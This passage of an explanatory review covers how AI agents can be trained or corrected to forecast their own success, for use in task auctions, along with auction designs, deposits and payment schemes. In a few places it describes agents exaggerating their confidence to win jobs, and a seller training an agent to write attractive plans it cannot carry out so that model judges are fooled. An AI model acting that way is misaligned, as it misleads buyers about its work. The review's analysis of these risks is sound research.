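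The first term falls without limit as success becomes rare, so the training keeps pushing the model to solve tasks.

On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, the most cautious setting (u = 0.8) cut the error rate from 79.1% to 8.9% and lowered the success rate by only 3.1 percentage points. The model still answered more often than its reward justified. Under that reward, an answer was worth giving only if its chance of being right was above 80%, but the success rate can't have been above 17.8%, so at most two thirds of the model's answers were right. Even so, it made fewer errors and solved more problems than a model trained with Damani and colleagues' reward and told to answer only when its confidence exceeded a fixed threshold.

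### Scoring every step against the final outcome

An agent on a long task needs to know whether the whole attempt will succeed, and a single correct step is weak evidence of that. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, had an agent state its confidence in eventual success at every step. When the attempt ended, each step earned 1 − (c − y)², where c was the confidence stated at that step and y was the final outcome. The agent ran on Qwen2.5-7B in three simple text environments: household tasks (ALFWorld), adventure games (TextWorld) and a simulated online shop (WebShop).

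Hathidara first trained the agent on recorded attempts. The table shows how well its confidence at each step predicted the outcome.

| AUROC | ALFWorld | TextWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| After training | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| Step number and output length alone | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| After training, adjusted for both | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.81 |

In two of the three environments, a formula using only the step number and output length did better than the trained agent. Failed attempts tend to run longer, so reaching a late step is a sign of failure. The last row shows that the agent had learned something beyond these two cues, though less than the second row suggests.

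Hathidara then trained the agent on its own live attempts in ALFWorld, where it succeeded about 20% of the time. Four versions of the reward lowered ECE from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12 without reducing success. Much of the improvement came from learning that success was rare. Mean confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%, while 5.7% of steps belonged to successful attempts. An agent that always stated 5.7% confidence would have had a Brier score of 0.054, and the trained agents scored between 0.044 and 0.054.

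The AUROC at the first step is better evidence of learning, because step number can't affect it. It rose from 0.56 before training to between 0.64 and 0.70 after it. All attempts at a task begin with the same information, so the agent had learned to recognise which tasks it would fail. The agent did not detectably improve at telling which of several attempts at the same task would fail. Its AUROC for those comparisons, over the first three steps, was 0.61 before training and between 0.59 and 0.66 after it. In TextWorld, this ability improved when measured over the first few steps, but not over the full attempt.

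An operator could use such training to choose jobs, but has less reason to rely on it for stopping a run that is going wrong. Even for choosing jobs, the benefit is mainly in knowing sooner which ones the agent is likely to complete. When Hathidara kept only the half of the tasks with the highest confidence over the first three steps, the untrained agent succeeded on 36% of them and the trained agents on 35 to 36%. Knowing sooner still helps a bidder, which must set its price before those steps. The evidence comes from one training run per version of the reward, and live results in WebShop were inconclusive. A 14-billion-parameter model improved slightly in ALFWorld.

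### When training changes the ability being assessed

In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained six models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to read a question and decide, before answering, whether to solve it or delegate it to a stronger model. To find the right decision, they had each model try every question five times. A maths question counted as solvable if at least one answer was right, and a multiple-choice science question if at least three were. The maths rule is generous if an agent gets only one attempt, because a model with a 20% chance of success per attempt has a 67% chance of succeeding at least once in five.

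The same network both judges and solves, so training it to judge which problems it can solve can leave it unable to solve some of them. The researchers therefore measured each model's ability again after training and compared its decisions with the new measurements. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B. Decision quality is macro-F1, which gives equal weight to the two kinds of decision and is 1 if all decisions are right.

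| Training | Maths: decision quality | Maths: ability kept | Science: decision quality | Science: ability kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.51 | 100% | 0.42 | 100% |
| Imitating correct decisions | 0.41 | 13% | 0.31 | 21% |
| Imitating decisions with a stronger model's explanations | 0.64 | 96% | 0.64 | 88% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.80 | 101% | 0.64 | 102% |

Training the model to imitate decisions without explanations nearly destroyed its ability to solve problems. Adding explanations preserved most of that ability, and reinforcement learning, which rewarded right decisions and penalised wrong ones, preserved all of it. But reinforcement learning did not always give the best decisions: on science, Qwen3-14B scored 0.57 with it, compared with 0.61 after imitating its own explanations.

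Knowing how often to attempt a problem is easier than knowing which problems to attempt. A version of Qwen3-4B trained to imitate a stronger model's explanations chose to solve 82.4% of the maths questions and could solve 81.8%. But only 79.0% of its decisions were right, compared with the 81.8% that would have been right if it had attempted every question. After reinforcement learning, 87.8% of decisions were right.

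Some of what the models learned carried over to other subjects. Training on maths alone raised Qwen3-1.7B's decision quality on 722 Python problems from 0.36 to 0.64. Qwen3-4B, trained on maths, attempted 91% of the easiest problems in an unfamiliar maths collection and 6% of the hardest. But its decision quality on science was only 0.51, compared with 0.64 after training on science.

A model might do all this by learning which problems are hard for language models in general. To check, Yang and colleagues had another model, OLMoE, attempt each Python problem 32 times. After they controlled for OLMoE's success rate, the Qwen models' decisions still correlated at 0.22 to 0.32 with their own success rates. Delegating the problems OLMoE failed most often gave decisions worse by 0.05 to 0.06. This is better evidence of self-knowledge than there is for most untrained models. But OLMoE is only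 one model from a different family, and a buyer could use records from several models more similar to the bidder.

The researchers also tested whether delegation helped. Qwen3-4B answered 69% of the maths questions correctly, and a much larger Qwen model answered 86% correctly. When Qwen3-4B decided which questions to pass on, the pair got 80% right, compared with 72% when the same number of questions was picked at random. Each decision took 0.39 seconds on average. A customer who cared only about accuracy would still have done better to send every question to the larger model.

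### Correcting bids before an auction

An operator can leave the model alone and correct its stated confidence instead. *Agora* does this in two stages. It first groups tasks by similarity and fits a separate correction for each group, using results from public benchmarks. If it can then check finished work, it adjusts the corrected estimate after each result:

new log-odds = α × old log-odds + β.

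The formula multiplies the log-odds of a probability p, log(p / (1 − p)), by α and then adds β. With α = 0.5 and β = −1, for example, 95% becomes 62% and 80% becomes 42%. This keeps one agent's estimates in the same order, so it can't help that agent tell which jobs it will do well and which it will do badly. It can still change which agent wins a job, because an agent that always exaggerates no longer beats a more capable rival that gives more modest estimates.

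The table compares the stronger single model with auctions between two models, with and without the correction. The last two tests include images.

| Test | Single model | Auction, uncorrected | Auction, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 89.5% | 90.0% | 93.3% |
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 68.1% | 67.5% | 71.9% |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 44.2% | 42.3% | 44.4% |
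| SPIQA (scientific papers) | 48.2% | 46.9% | 56.9% |
| MathVision (maths with images) | 53.3% | 49.3% | 55.3% |

The correction improved every auction, but the advantage over a single model has other causes too. On MMLU-Pro, splitting questions into steps raised accuracy to 70.0% without any auction. Adding the auction raised it to 70.7%, and telling the system which earlier answers were right raised it to 71.9%. AIME has only 30 problems, so one more right answer adds 3.3 points.

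The small gain on SciCode shows that a correction can fail on tasks unlike those it was fitted to. *Agora* fitted its correction to competitive programming, but SciCode tests scientific code. The largest gain came on SPIQA, where one model was much better at finding the relevant material and the other at reasoning about it. A fixed rule that assigned each model the stage it was better at might have captured much of that gain without bids.

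### Judging plans instead of forecasts

A buyer can also ask bidders for plans and then judge those plans. *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (Alazraki, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four Qwen3 agents of 4 to 32 billion parameters on 753 search and coding tasks. Each agent wrote a short plan. The system estimated each plan's cost from its length and the model's price per token, since longer plans tend to lead to longer and less reliable work. It estimated the plan's value from scores of 0 to 5 given by all four agents and from how unpredictable the wording was, a rough sign of how much information the plan contained. The plan with the lowest cost minus value won.

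If the cheapest agent did not win, agents cheaper than the winner could revise their plans after seeing winning and losing plans for similar tasks. The system solved 67.3% of search tasks, compared with 63.8% for the largest agent alone, and 61.1% of coding tasks, compared with 58.4%. It used the largest agent 52% less and cut costs by 35%. The bidding added less than 1% to the cost. Routers that read only the task description usually saved less money or solved fewer tasks. On the hardest coding tasks, one such router solved 6.3%, compared with 22.8% for the largest agent.

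The savings match the fall in the average price per token, so they seem to ignore differences in how many tokens the agents used. Fradkin and Krishnan do not count this system as a true market, because agents don't set prices based on their own chances of success and costs. A buyer who wants the work done may not care about that. A more practical concern is that the system stores which plans won the auction, not which ones led to successful work. In an open market, a seller could train an agent to write short, attractive plans that it can't carry out. Judges drawn from similar models might miss the same flaws in those plans, as they often do in finished repairs.

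### Scoring auctions, checks and deposits

Governments have long bought complex work from bidders who differ in more than price. Che (1993), in *Design Competition through Multidimensional Auctions*, analysed auctions in which firms offer both a price and a level of quality, and the buyer ranks the offers by a formula announced in advance. If the buyer can commit to a formula, the best one gives quality less weight than it has in the buyer's own preferences, which limits how much efficient firms can profit from private knowledge of their costs. Asker and Cantillon (2008), in *Properties of scoring auctions*, showed that such auctions serve buyers better than choosing the lowest price among offers that meet a minimum quality.

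These models suit promises that a buyer can hold a seller to, such as a delivery date. A buyer can't hold a seller to a promised chance of success on a single job, because the job can fail even if the seller's 90% estimate was honest. The buyer can use its own record of the agent in the formula, or pay the agent for forecasts that prove accurate over many jobs.

*Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a way to pay agents for accurate forecasts of their own success without checking every job. The platform checks a random share of outcomes and scores the forecasts for those jobs with the Brier reward. If it checks one job in ten, it multiplies the score by ten, which keeps the expected payment the same as if it checked every job. If the largest bonus is $10 per job, an agent that believes its chance of success is 60% but reports 90% lowers its expected bonus by 0.3²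 × $10 = $0.90. If the exaggeration wins a job that brings $4 in profit, the largest bonus would have to exceed about $44 to deter it.

A deposit discourages weak bidders more directly. In one of Ramchurn's examples, an agent receives 0.7 if it succeeds and pays 0.3 if it fails. Ignoring costs, only agents with at least a 30% chance of success have reason to take part. For the web-shop agent, forfeiting a $20 deposit on failure would raise the lowest acceptable chance of success from 25% to 50%. As with other penalties, an agent that has a 40% chance but estimates it at 60% will still accept, though the deposit compensates the owner if it fails.

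Payment by results has other requirements. Zhao, Ramchurn and Jennings showed in *Fault Tolerant Mechanism Design for General Task Allocation* that Porter and colleagues' auction works only if agents are risk-neutral, but the models that Barkan and colleagues tested behaved as if they were risk-averse. The parties also need to agree on what counts as success. Ramchurn points out that an honest performer can mislead a buyer if it thinks it has succeeded and the buyer disagrees, which is one reason to include other buyers' reports in its reputation.

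### When records can replace self-knowledge

A buyer can set a price from an agent's record alone, without asking the agent anything, when the agent does many similar jobs, someone checks the results, and the agent stays the same. If the agent's true success rate is 60%, its recorded rate over 20 jobs will typically be off by about 11 percentage points, and over 100 jobs by about 5.

An agent's record of past results can quickly become misleading when its operator installs a new model. Suppose an agent has succeeded in half of 100 jobs, and its new model succeeds 80% of the time. After 20 more jobs, the combined record will show a success rate of only about 55%. Discarding the old results removes this bias but leaves just 20 jobs to judge by. Training the agent to assess itself doesn't avoid the problem, because that training can also go out of date. When Yang and colleagues used decisions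 trained for Qwen3-8B to choose questions for the weaker Qwen3-1.7B, the share of questions the weaker model attempted was 11 points too high. With decisions trained for the weaker model, the share was off by 0.3 points.

Records also don't show differences between jobs in the same category or anything the operator has added to the agent's memory. To test whether the agent's own estimates reflect these, a buyer can fit one model to past outcomes using the records alone and another using the records and the agent's estimates, then compare how well they predict the outcomes of new jobs.

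For an unfamiliar job, both sources are weak. There are no records of similar jobs, and the training methods and *Agora*'s correction all worked less well on material unlike what their developers had used. The buyer may do better to pay for a short investigation before asking for a price. In one ALFWorld test, Hathidara's untrained agent reported exactly 50% confidence on every task at the first step. Its average confidence over the first three steps, when it had seen some results of its actions, separated the tasks it would solve from those it would fail with an AUROC of 0.83.
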